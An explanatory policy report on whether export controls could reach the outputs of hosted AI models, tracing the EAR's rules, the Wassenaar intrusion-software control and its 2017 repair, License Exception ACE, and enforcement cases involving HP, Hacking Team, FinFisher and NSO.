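# Can Export Controls Target What a Hosted AI Model Produces?

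## What do export controls control, and what does a hosted AI model send to its user?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information to a foreign country or a foreign person. States use them to keep adversaries from getting weapons and "dual-use" products, which are civilian products that also have military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the dual-use controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes.

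A hosted AI model runs on its provider's servers. People use it over the internet and receive answers it generates on request, without getting a copy of the model. Some answers could help a person break into a network or design a weapon. Whether export controls can usefully apply to such answers depends largely on what the law counts as an export and what a hosted model transmits. The question became practical on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

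### How an item comes under control

The EAR apply to "items", meaning physical goods, software and technology. BIS defines technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development, production, use or repair of an item. The information can take any form, from a blueprint to a conversation.

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, the regulations cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain US parts or are made using US technology. Most of this can be exported without a licence. "Subject to the EAR" means only that BIS has jurisdiction, and an exporter needs a licence only if another provision requires one, which happens in two main ways.

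The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical traits. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 5D002, an entry for encryption software, the 5 marks the category that includes information security and the D marks software. An E in place of the D would mark technology. Each entry also gives reasons for control, which an exporter checks against a chart of countries to see which destinations need a licence. Items that fit no entry are labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

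Many control-list entries cover only things "specially designed" for a purpose. BIS gives the example of an entry for devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener also sends a coded signal, and someone could wire it to a charge, but the entry does not cover it because its range is short and its signals are not specific to blasting caps. Controls on technology use the word "required" in a similar way. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they apply only to information required to reach the performance or functions for which the underlying item is listed. SIPRI therefore expects basic machine-learning algorithms to be uncontrolled in most cases, because they serve so many purposes, even where a finished model built with them would be controlled.

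The other way to control an item is by what the recipient will do with it, in which case its technical traits hardly matter. *Part 744—Control Policy*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a licence for anything subject to the EAR, on the list or off it, if the exporter knows that it will go into nuclear explosives, certain missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and infers that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. Other sections of Part 744 restrict sales to named organisations and to military users in particular countries.

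BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by writing to it, without first issuing a public rule. Trade lawyers call this an "is-informed letter". For the weapons uses just described, BIS may tell a person that a specific export needs a licence, or that all exports of specified items to a certain end user do, because of an unacceptable risk that the items will be used in such a programme. A senior official must give or direct the notice. It may be oral, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. A company notified while goods are in transit must stop the transaction. BIS has similar powers in several other sections of the same part.

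Is-informed letters can impose a licence requirement on items that needed no licence the day before. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), BIS wrote to chip companies in 2022 before its October rule on chip exports to China. The letters appeal to the government because they are fast, but they are a problem for everyone else because only the recipient necessarily knows what the requirement is.

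### What counts as an export, and what escapes

Controls on an item take effect only when somebody does something with it, such as shipping or transmitting it out of the United States. For technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read), BIS also controls "deemed exports", which can happen inside the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. The colleague counts as foreign unless he or she is a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of one of a few protected categories, such as refugees.

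Revealing controlled technology or source code is called a "release". It can happen when someone learns the technology or code by inspecting an item, or through a spoken or written exchange in the United States or abroad. Anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release, needs the same permission as for the technology itself. BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets BIS standards and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo.

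BIS can define "export" broadly, as it does for encryption software. Making certain programs available for people abroad to download counts as an export unless the person offering them takes adequate precautions. For some products, these include automatically checking whether the requesting machine has a foreign government's internet address. But the rule still covers only the transfer of a copy of the program.

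When an export would need a licence, the exporter either applies to BIS for one or relies on a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. One exception lets a seller send the information a buyer needs to operate equipment that was lawfully exported earlier. No exception overrides the bans on exports for missile or chemical and biological weapons uses.

An exclusion is stronger, because it takes the information out of the EAR entirely. The most important one, in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on its further spread, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. It does not apply to some encryption software or to computer files that let a machine produce a gun or its frame. Separate exclusions cover fundamental research, university catalogue courses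 and the contents of published patents. The reasons for these exclusions are practical as well as principled, since requiring a licence for facts that anyone can look up would burden researchers without keeping those facts from an adversary.

Civil liability under these rules is strict, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out, so even an unintentional violation can be expensive.

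### The military rules and the international lists

The State Department applies a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List and to the "technical data" about them. Anything the ITAR control exclusively is not subject to the EAR. So the State Department regulates exports of the design of a missile's guidance system, while BIS regulates exports of the design of a controlled civilian machine tool.

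The EAR and the ITAR both cover information needed to make or use a controlled item, and both exclude information that is already public, but they differ in how they define public information and treat nationality. The ITAR exclusion for the "public domain" depends on a list of specific channels, such as bookshops and public libraries, and Just Security's article describes the EAR's test for published material as broader. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, a deemed export under the EAR goes to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it goes to every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held, as well as any country of permanent residency. BIS would therefore treat an engineer who gave up Iranian citizenship and became Canadian as a Canadian recipient, while the State Department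 would treat the same engineer as both Canadian and Iranian.

Much of the American dual-use list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement founded in The Hague in December 1995. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* puts its membership at 42. The members keep two common lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use items. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a new entry. The WTO describes the decisions as politically binding, but an entry binds exporters only after their government writes it into its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement itself describes its measures as "implemented on the basis of national discretion".

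That step takes time. The Brussels Times reported in September 2026, in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, that the European Commission had just brought the EU's dual-use list into line with decisions that Wassenaar and two similar groups took in 2025. The results can also differ between countries because, as SIPRI notes, governments do not all read "specially designed" in the same way. In 2013, Wassenaar's members agreed on the list entry closest to this report's subject. It concerns "intrusion software", roughly software that defeats a device's protections to take data or run outside instructions.

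### What a hosted model sends

A user of a hosted model types a request, called a prompt, into a web page or has a program send it through the provider's programming interface (API). The prompt goes to a data centre, where the provider's computers split it into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and run them through the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. This calculation gives a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The provider may also run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

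Then the answer goes back to the user. It may be an explanation, a drawing written as code, a working program, or a series of commands for the user's own machine. The user can keep it and pass it on, but the weights stay on the host's servers, and anyone who wants another answer has to ask the hosted model again. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer, and remove its safeguards.

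The procedure for an ordinary export is hard to apply to a hosted model's answers. When a company plans to send a technical drawing abroad, its lawyers can read the drawing, find the right ECCN, check the buyer and apply for a licence before the company sends it. A hosted model's answer does not exist until the user asks for it, and the same prompt may produce a different text the next day, so nobody can classify the answer in advance.

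### Three things a control could attach to

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things a government could control: the model's weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any access to the running model. A government worried about dangerous answers might choose any of them, since restricting each could help keep those answers from an attacker.

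Suppose a developer in Jakarta maintains a small program that unpacks compressed files. The program crashes on certain files, and she suspects a security flaw. She pastes the relevant code into a hosted American model and asks what is wrong, whether an attacker could exploit it, and how to fix it. The model sends back a description of the memory error, a short script that creates a file to trigger the crash, and a corrected version of her code.

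If the control attaches to the weights, the legal question is whether anyone has exported or released them. The developer has not received them, so the control does not cover her conversation. It would matter if the provider copied the model to a data centre in Indonesia, if a thief took the file, or if a foreign engineer on the provider's staff could open it. The US control list gained an entry for certain weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule behind the entry, and deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

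If the control attaches to individual answers, somebody has to read what the model sent the developer. That person must decide whether the description of the error is "technology" required for an item on the list, and whether the script is a kind of software the list covers. The corrected code needs review too, because anyone who compares it with the old version can see where the flaw was. If any of the three meets an entry, the reviewer must also check whether the same information is already public. The result also depends on who receives it. Just Security's article gives examples in which the information stays the same and the recipient changes: a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, a South African in the United States may set off the deemed-export rule, and for a Russian in Russia the law may forbid the transfer outright. The authorities would also have to decide who the exporter was,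 since the developer asked for the text and the provider's machine composed it.

If the control covers any use of the running model, the content of the answer is irrelevant. The question is whether a person abroad who sends a prompt and gets a reply has received an export, even though no copy of the model has moved. Rozenshtein observes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The June order, as Anthropic described it, was this broad, covering all access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Under such an order, the developer in Jakarta would need the same permission to ask about her security flaw as to have the model translate a menu.

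## What did the 2013 intrusion-software control cover, and why did its definition fail?

In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added a class of hacking tools to their dual-use list. The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists three new entries for "intrusion software" (4.A.5, 4.D.4 and 4.E.1.c) and a new definition of the term. When the United States proposed to adopt them in 2015, security researchers objected that the definition covered their own work as well as spyware. The members had narrowed the entries by the end of 2017, and an American version took effect only in March 2022.

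### The spyware trade behind the control

Some companies sell governments software for spying on individuals. A typical product puts a hidden program on the target's phone or computer and gives the customer a console for controlling it and reading what it collects. *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019) traces the 2013 control entries to proposals by France and the United Kingdom. Non-governmental organisations had warned that repressive governments were using such products to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters.

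The campaign group Privacy International cautiously welcomed the 2013 additions to the Wassenaar list. In a statement carried by IFEX, a free-expression network, it called them the first recognition that spying tools used by police and intelligence agencies needed export controls. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, considered them less new because the list already contained some privacy-related controls.

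### What the entries covered

A commercial spyware system has two main parts: the hidden program on the target's device, and the equipment the customer uses to build that program, get it onto the device and direct it. Wassenaar's term for the hidden program is "intrusion software". The 2013 control was aimed at the customer's equipment, and no entry covered intrusion software by itself.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (14) 2* (2015) contains the original wording. Entry 4.A.5 covered systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Entry 4.D.4 covered software for the same purposes, and 4.E.1.c covered technology for developing intrusion software. Two older, more general entries widened the control. Entry 4.D.1.a covered software for developing or producing the listed tools, and 4.E.1.a covered the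 technology for developing, producing or using them.

Malware constantly crosses borders on infected laptops and in the samples that antivirus companies send one another. Leaving the malware itself off the list therefore avoided treating many of its victims as exporters who needed a licence.

Entry 4.E.1.c removed much of this relief, because it covered the knowledge needed to write programs that the list did not otherwise control. Spyware makers depend on that knowledge, but so does anyone who studies attacks in order to stop them. Unlike entry 4.E.1.a, 4.E.1.c also does not refer to Wassenaar's General Technology Note, which limits controls to information "required" for a listed item. BIS added the word "required" when it described the entry in 2015, but the US text of 2021 omits it.

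### The definition, clause by clause

BIS printed the full definition in its proposed rule of 20 May 2015 (Federal Register, 2015). A program had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software.

Under the first condition, the program's developer must have specially built or adapted it to hide from "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. The definition gives three examples of countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running stored data as instructions. Address space layout randomisation puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so attackers cannot easily find them. Sandboxing confines a program so that a break-in does not spread to the rest of the machine.

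To meet the second condition, the program must either extract or change the device's data, or change the "standard execution path" of another program so that instructions from outside can run.

Notes to the definition exclude debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), programs that enforce copyright restrictions, and programs that owners or manufacturers install to track or recover a device.

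The first condition is too broad because ordinary computers and phones come with these countermeasures switched on. An exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, usually has to get past at least one of them to work. Most working exploits therefore meet the condition, including demonstrations meant to help the manufacturer.

The second condition excludes very little, because almost all software reads or changes data. Redirecting another program's execution is the central step in many attacks, but security products also insert instructions into other programs to monitor them, and some update systems replace faulty code while it is running. Many of these products would fall outside the definition because they were not designed to evade or defeat protections. But some security tools would fall within it, such as the test programs that try to avoid detection, which a company needs to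 check whether its antivirus product detects an attack.

The definition does not depend on whether the device's owner has consented. Testers hired by a bank to break into its network may use software with the same technical traits as the software a secret police force uses to break into a journalist's phone.

The other surveillance control that Wassenaar adopted in 2013, entry 5.A.1.j, covers equipment that monitors internet traffic on networks as large as a national backbone. The equipment must analyse the traffic, extract and index its content, and be specially designed to search by personal details, such as a name or phone number, and to map people's relationships. Equipment that lacks any one of these functions is outside the entry, as is equipment specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality. BIS noted in the Federal Register (2021) that this entry had drawn far fewer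 comments than the others. That may be partly because few companies make such equipment. But 5.A.1.j also describes a whole product and its purpose, while the definition of intrusion software describes techniques that many different products share.

### A researcher reports a flaw

Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a document viewer made by a company in Munich. To prove that an attacker could exploit it, she creates a document that launches the computer's calculator when someone opens it in the viewer. She wants to send the company the document, a written explanation of how it works, and a script that generates versions of it for other releases of the viewer.

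The viewer runs in a sandbox, and the operating system randomises its memory. The code in her document must defeat both protections to start the calculator, and she wrote it to do so, which meets the first condition. The code meets the second by diverting the viewer from its own instructions to hers. It is therefore intrusion software, even though she does not want to intrude on anyone.

No entry covers the code by itself, but her explanation falls under 4.E.1.c because it teaches the reader how to develop intrusion software. The script falls under 4.D.4 because it generates intrusion software.

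She could have stayed outside the definition by sending a file that only crashes the viewer, since a crash does not normally extract data or run anyone's instructions. But software companies receive many crash reports and have to decide which bugs to fix first. A working demonstration shows them that an attacker could do real damage with this bug.

### The American proposal of 2015

Some countries applied the new entries immediately, and the EU's version entered into force on 31 December 2014. The United States does not adopt Wassenaar's changes automatically, and BIS asked for public comment before deciding how to apply the new entries.

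Under BIS's proposal, the researcher would have needed a licence to send her explanation and script to Munich, or to any other destination except Canada. BIS would have allowed no licence exceptions other than parts of the one for governments, such as those covering exports to the US government or on its behalf. Discussing the explanation with an Indian colleague in the same Chicago office could also have required a licence, as a deemed export.

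BIS would have looked favourably on applications to send these items to "foreign commercial partners" in certain friendly countries. But it defined such partners as businesses bound by contract to the American company, so a stranger who reported a flaw would not have qualified. BIS would also have started from a presumption of denial for rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence deep in a system, and for anything with "zero-day" capabilities. A zero-day flaw is one the manufacturer does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, which is the kind most worth reporting.

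Because published information lies outside the EAR, the researcher could have posted her explanation on a public website without a licence. The rule was meant to keep attack methods from hostile governments, but it would have made it easier for her to publish one than to warn the manufacturer first.

BIS's own description of the proposal in the Federal Register shows that it covered defensive work. BIS wrote that the entries for systems and software included penetration-testing products, which companies use to look for weaknesses in networks. It described the controlled technology as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices".

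BIS called the proposed rule's effect on businesses "unknown" and asked companies whether it would harm their legitimate vulnerability research and testing. It believed that most of the products were already controlled because they contained encryption. But most encryption products qualified for a licence exception, which the proposal would have removed for these products. BIS planned to compensate by issuing broad licences for certain types of users and destinations. Applicants would have had to describe a product's security functions, explain how it excluded rootkit and zero-day capabilities or disclose that it had them, and provide parts of the source code on request.

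### The objections, and how BIS answered them

BIS received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said the entries were too broad and failed, as a technical matter, to describe what governments wanted to control. They also said the entries put a heavy licensing burden on transactions that improve security, and warned that the entry for technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

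Lichtenbaum and colleagues describe some of the cases that commenters put to BIS. In one, a researcher discovers a flaw in a foreign company's software but has to wait for a licence before telling the company. In another, the victim of an attack needs a licence to share an infected device with forensic specialists abroad. The victim could need a licence even though malware itself was left off the list, because malware often carries its own code for spreading to other machines or contacting its controller, and that code could count as software for delivering or communicating with intrusion software.

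Commenters also feared that the control would cover penetration-testing products, self-updating antivirus programs, and even general-purpose programming environments. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* adds to this list proofs that a flaw can be exploited and tools that generate exploits automatically. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) gives the example of Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing exploits. In the United States, the exclusion for published software would probably have exempted Metasploit's free, open-source edition but not the paid one.

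A review by Access Now compared both 2013 controls with the technical documentation of existing products and found the controls narrowly tailored. That method works well for checking whether a definition covers the products it was written for, but it is less likely to reveal what else the definition covers. Access Now also joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and other groups in a comment to BIS, which Lichtenbaum and colleagues cite among those expressing serious concern about overbreadth. Groups that had reason to want spyware controlled therefore shared some of industry's worries about the American text.

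The commenters' cases were hypothetical, and companies that sell security products had an interest in avoiding licences. But BIS itself named both penetration testing and vulnerability research when it described the scope, which supports the objection more strongly than the number of complaints does.

BIS first tried to clarify the proposal by publishing answers to 32 frequently asked questions, but these brought more criticism from industry. The House oversight committee also criticised the Commerce Department, according to Lawfare. On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry associations that the United States would not implement the 2013 intrusion-software controls and would ask Wassenaar to delete them.

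The other members did not agree to deletion in 2016, so the United States had to settle for amendments.

### The 2017 repair

BIS counts three significant changes from these negotiations. The first narrowed the entries for equipment and software from tools to "operate" or "communicate with" intrusion software to tools for its "command and control". Many defensive systems exchange data with malware, for instance to study how it behaves on a test machine, but far fewer send it commands. BIS dates this wording to the changes published in December 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists only a new note at 4.D.4 and no change at 4.A.5, so members had probably agreed the wording a year earlier.

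The new note at 4.D.4 excludes software that only provides updates or upgrades. The exclusion applies only if the owner or administrator of the receiving system has authorised the update, and the update does not turn the updated program into intrusion software or a tool that 4.D.4 covers. This protects automatic updating, which delivers new code to other people's machines. It also makes the owner's permission part of the test, which the 2013 text did not do.

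The change that mattered most to researchers was a note exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology entries, 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c. Disclosure means identifying, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, so that they can resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for dealing with it. A further note preserves the authorities' right to check that exporters are complying.

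The Chicago researcher could now send her explanation to Munich without a licence, but 4.E.1.c would still apply if she sold the same explanation to a spyware company. Wassenaar's table of changes for 2017 shows no amendment to the definition of intrusion software, so the technical test remained in place. The negotiators had added a second test, based on who receives the information and why.

They had little choice, because honest demonstrations and attacks often use the same techniques. A narrower description of the code would have either exempted spyware or continued to restrict researchers. The two cases differ in facts that aren't in the code, such as the recipient's job and the owner's consent.

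However, the exclusion covers only technology, and the software control, 4.D.4, has no exclusion for disclosure or incident response. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the exclusion as a solution for defenders who share the tools that criminals use to control botnets (networks of hijacked computers). But a captured botnet-control program and a researcher's script are both software. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) still found many difficult problems in applying multilateral export controls to offensive security tools.

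### License Exception ACE

In October 2018, BIS updated the US list to match other Wassenaar decisions of 2017 but again left out the intrusion-software entries. It adopted them, with the 2017 changes, on 21 October 2021 as 4A005, 4D004 and 4E001.c. The Commerce Department wanted to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices", according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS planned for the rule to take effect in January 2022 but postponed it to 7 March.

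The new rule still listed the tools for national-security reasons, but it created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Exporters can use ACE for most destinations without filing paperwork. Its limits depend on the recipient's country, whether the recipient is a government, and what the exporter knows about the intended use.

ACE is unavailable for exports to countries under the strictest US embargoes. It is also generally unavailable for governments in Country Group D, a set of lists of countries that raise national-security or weapons-proliferation concerns or are under an arms embargo. Private recipients face restrictions only in countries on the national-security or arms-embargo list. Even there, ACE covers "favorable treatment" users, BIS's term for banks and other financial firms, insurers, civilian medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies.

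The table below applies these rules to the researcher's script, assuming she neither knows nor has reason to know that the recipient will use it against computer systems without their owners' permission.

| Recipient of the script | Does ACE cover the export? |
|---|---|
| The software company in Munich | Yes |
| A bank or hospital in China | Yes |
| Another private company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
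| A Chinese government agency, or someone acting for it | No |
| A private company in Israel | Yes |
| Israel's national incident response team | Yes, for disclosure, incident response or related investigations |
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | No |

In some of these cases, her written explanation would face fewer restrictions than the script. The exclusion at 4E001 applies regardless of the type of user receiving the information, so she could explain a flaw to a Chinese state body responsible for fixing it, even though she could not send that body her script under ACE.

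An exporter may not use ACE for any recipient if she knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without the owner's authorisation. This restriction separates the bank's testers from the secret police, which the 2013 definition did not do. BIS later noticed that a seller could avoid the restriction by adding encryption to a hacking tool and exporting it under the separate exception for encryption products. In its final rule of May 2022 (Federal Register, 2022), it applied the same restriction to penetration-testing tools and several related items exported under that exception.

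### What remained in dispute

The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments. Some commenters thought the definitions of disclosure and incident response were still too narrow. Researchers often share information about flaws with colleagues who aren't responsible for fixing a particular product, and defenders exchange information to prevent incidents as well as to respond to them. BIS refused to widen the definitions. It said the control already didn't cover many of the activities the commenters mentioned, including sharing the tactics and techniques of malicious actors and identifying products that contain vulnerabilities, and it promised further guidance to clarify this. That may reassure a researcher who describes how an attack group operates, but it is less helpful to one who wants to send a fellow researcher a detailed method for building an exploit.

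Another commenter objected to the limit on people acting for governments. The commenter argued that exporters would have to ask about foreign researchers' affiliations before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation with people who look for flaws in return for rewards. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because without it a government in Country Group D could obtain the tools through an intermediary.

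BIS put the paperwork cost of the whole rule at $2,520 a year. It expected 170 additional licence applications, at about half an hour each and $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS replied that nobody had supplied a better figure. The estimate covers only the time needed to fill in applications, not the work of using ACE. An exporter who relies on ACE still has to find out who the recipient is, whether they work for a government and what they are likely to do with the tool.

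## What did that control do to defenders and to the spyware trade?

The objections of 2015 mostly concerned an American rule that never took effect. Japan, Canada and the members of the European Union applied the 2013 entries while the United States was still debating them, so the best evidence of the control's effects comes from those countries. That evidence includes one well-documented loss to defensive research and a few cases in which officials used the control against a spyware company, though spyware sales to repressive governments continued throughout.

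### HP's withdrawal from a hacking contest

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers break into phones, browsers and other products using flaws they have found. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), then owned by Hewlett-Packard (HP), sponsored it. According to Threatpost, ZDI bought every flaw contestants demonstrated and immediately shared the details with the manufacturer. Each success therefore involved two transfers of exploit information, from the researcher to HP and from HP to the manufacturer, and either could cross a border.

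News emerged in September 2015 that HP would not take part in the mobile edition of the contest, planned for November in Japan. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, the company blamed "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses". Jewel Timpe, a threat-research manager at HP, told Threatpost that the company had decided after consulting its legal and compliance experts, who could see no quick way to get a licence between a demonstration on stage and the handover to the manufacturer.

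The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, announced the news on a security mailing list. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (Ruiu, 2015), he called it the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording and asked for other sponsors so the contest could go ahead. HP had reportedly spent more than a million dollars on legal fees to study the new rules. Ruiu stood by that figure, but Timpe would not confirm it.

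HP still planned to take part in the next Pwn2Own in Vancouver. Ruiu and Timpe both said Canada's version of the control was much clearer than Japan's, although both countries were applying the same Wassenaar text. The broad definition therefore can't fully explain why HP pulled out in Japan. HP also left because it could not tell how Japanese officials would apply the rule.

The damage in Japan did not last. By 2017, ZDI was running the mobile contest in Tokyo and offering contestants more than $500,000. In *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, Childs (2017) expected it to be the largest mobile edition so far. The contest opened about a month before Wassenaar published its exemption for vulnerability disclosure, so the organisers held it without that exemption. By then, ZDI had passed from HP to Trend Micro, a Japanese security company that may have found Japanese licensing easier to deal with.

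### How much research did the control stop?

Beyond HP's withdrawal, the evidence of harm is largely anecdotal. There seems to be no systematic survey of researchers who withheld or delayed their work because of legal advice between 2013 and 2022. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that little harm occurred, because a researcher who decides not to report a flaw has no reason to say so. HP's decision became news because a large company had pulled out of a public event. But many independent researchers had probably never heard of Wassenaar and carried on as before.

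The EU is a better test than Japan. It applied the unamended text for at least three years and had many security researchers and companies. Nothing on record suggests that the control crippled their work, though some American commenters had warned it would.

Licensing figures also suggest that few researchers apply for permission. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that EU countries received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, of which only 18 concerned intrusion software. The number would be much higher if researchers routinely sought licences to send exploits abroad. But these figures are from after the 2017 repair, which removed the need for many such licences. They also don't measure the kind of harm HP described, since HP gave up without waiting for a refusal.

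### Hacking Team's licence

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments spyware that gave them real-time access to computers and phones. In 2014, Human Rights Watch documented that the Ethiopian government had used it against opposition members and journalists abroad, a case the group recalls in *Looking the Other Way* (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

Italy restricted Hacking Team's sales before the EU applied the Wassenaar entries. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* describes how the Italian economic development ministry imposed a "catch-all", a licence requirement for products that are not on a control list. The ministry acted because of human rights concerns, and Hacking Team had to seek approval for every export. The company turned to its contacts among senior officials and security agencies and warned them that the requirement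 could destroy it.

After the EU-wide rules took effect, the ministry gave Hacking Team a "global authorisation" in April 2015, which let it sell in 46 countries without further approval. Hacking Team therefore faced fewer checks after its product was added to the control list than before. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Ethiopia among the 46 countries. Officials had approved sales to Ethiopia in advance, a year after Human Rights Watch reported the abuses there.

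Hackers later broke into the company and published its internal files. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware* reports that the ministry revoked the global authorisation at the end of March 2016 and required individual licences again. The authorisation had two years left, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016), and the company's spokesman said it still expected approvals for sales outside the EU.

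The ministry made both decisions under the same list entry. Before the second, the leak had publicly revealed who the company's customers were. The control let officials act on that information quickly, without a criminal trial, but it had not made them look closely at those customers in 2015.

Hacking Team survived the revocation. A new owner took it over in 2019, and the business continued as Memento Labs, according to IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet.

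### The FinFisher prosecution

FinFisher, based in Munich, sold FinSpy, spyware that takes complete control of a phone. In the summer of 2017, FinSpy appeared on a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign website, disguised as an app for anti-government demonstrators.

The German case began in July 2019, when groups including Reporters Without Borders and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) filed a criminal complaint against the FinFisher companies (ECCHR, *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations*, 2023). Prosecutors authorised searches in Germany and Romania in October 2020 and later seized the companies' accounts. ECCHR reports that FinFisher then had to stop doing business, and it filed for insolvency in early 2022.

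In May 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managing directors with intentionally selling surveillance software outside the EU without licences. They allege that FinFisher signed a €5.04 million contract with Turkey's National Intelligence Organization in January 2015. The managers allegedly concealed the deal by moving the technology through a company they had set up in Bulgaria, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany prosecutor indicted FinFisher managers*. Prosecutors also said the managers had never "even applied for" export licences, according to a translation in Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023).

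The alleged contract came only weeks after the EU's version of the Wassenaar entries took effect, which gave prosecutors a fairly simple offence to prove. They have to show that the managers knowingly exported a product without the required licence, but not that Turkish agents misused it or that the managers wanted them to. A contract with a price and a named customer is also much easier to present in court than a covert hacking operation.

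But prosecutors brought the charges more than eight years after the alleged contract, and there appears to have been no verdict by late 2026. FinFisher closed because of the investigation and the seizure of its accounts, before any court decided whether its managers broke the law.

### NSO, Candiru and the Entity List

Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and licenses spyware exports under its own law. It licensed exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus program can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. In July 2021, news organisations began reporting that NSO's customers had used Pegasus against dozens of journalists, activists and others around the world.

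The United States could not revoke an Israeli licence, so it restricted what NSO could buy. In November 2021, BIS put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send them items subject to the EAR. BIS said in *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) that it had evidence the two companies had developed spyware and supplied it to foreign governments that used it to target journalists, activists and others.

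BIS could list the companies without defining intrusion software. It had only to identify them and explain why their conduct harmed American interests. The listing therefore created no new licensing burden for researchers, except any who dealt with those companies. It also did not prohibit NSO from selling Pegasus.

In 2023, BIS added four companies from the Intellexa and Cytrox spyware group to its Entity List, as described in HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. The companies were in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia. The first three countries belong to both the EU and Wassenaar, so the companies there were already subject to the kind of licensing meant to prevent abusive sales.

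NSO clearly regards its listing as a serious problem. It spent at least $7.6 million on its lobbying campaign between 2020 and 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump*, though part of that period came before the listing. American investors have since agreed to buy the company, and it appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Kabri reports in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that NSO's executives hope the sale will help get it off the list. NSO was still listed in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

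However, American policy may be softening. Around the start of 2026, the United States lifted sanctions on Intellexa executives, according to *Spyware firm NSO's chief steps down as U.S. lifts sanctions* (2026). Those sanctions were separate from the Entity List.

The American listing also doesn't bind other governments. Human Rights Watch found that Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with NSO, holds Bulgarian export licences that run until 2028.

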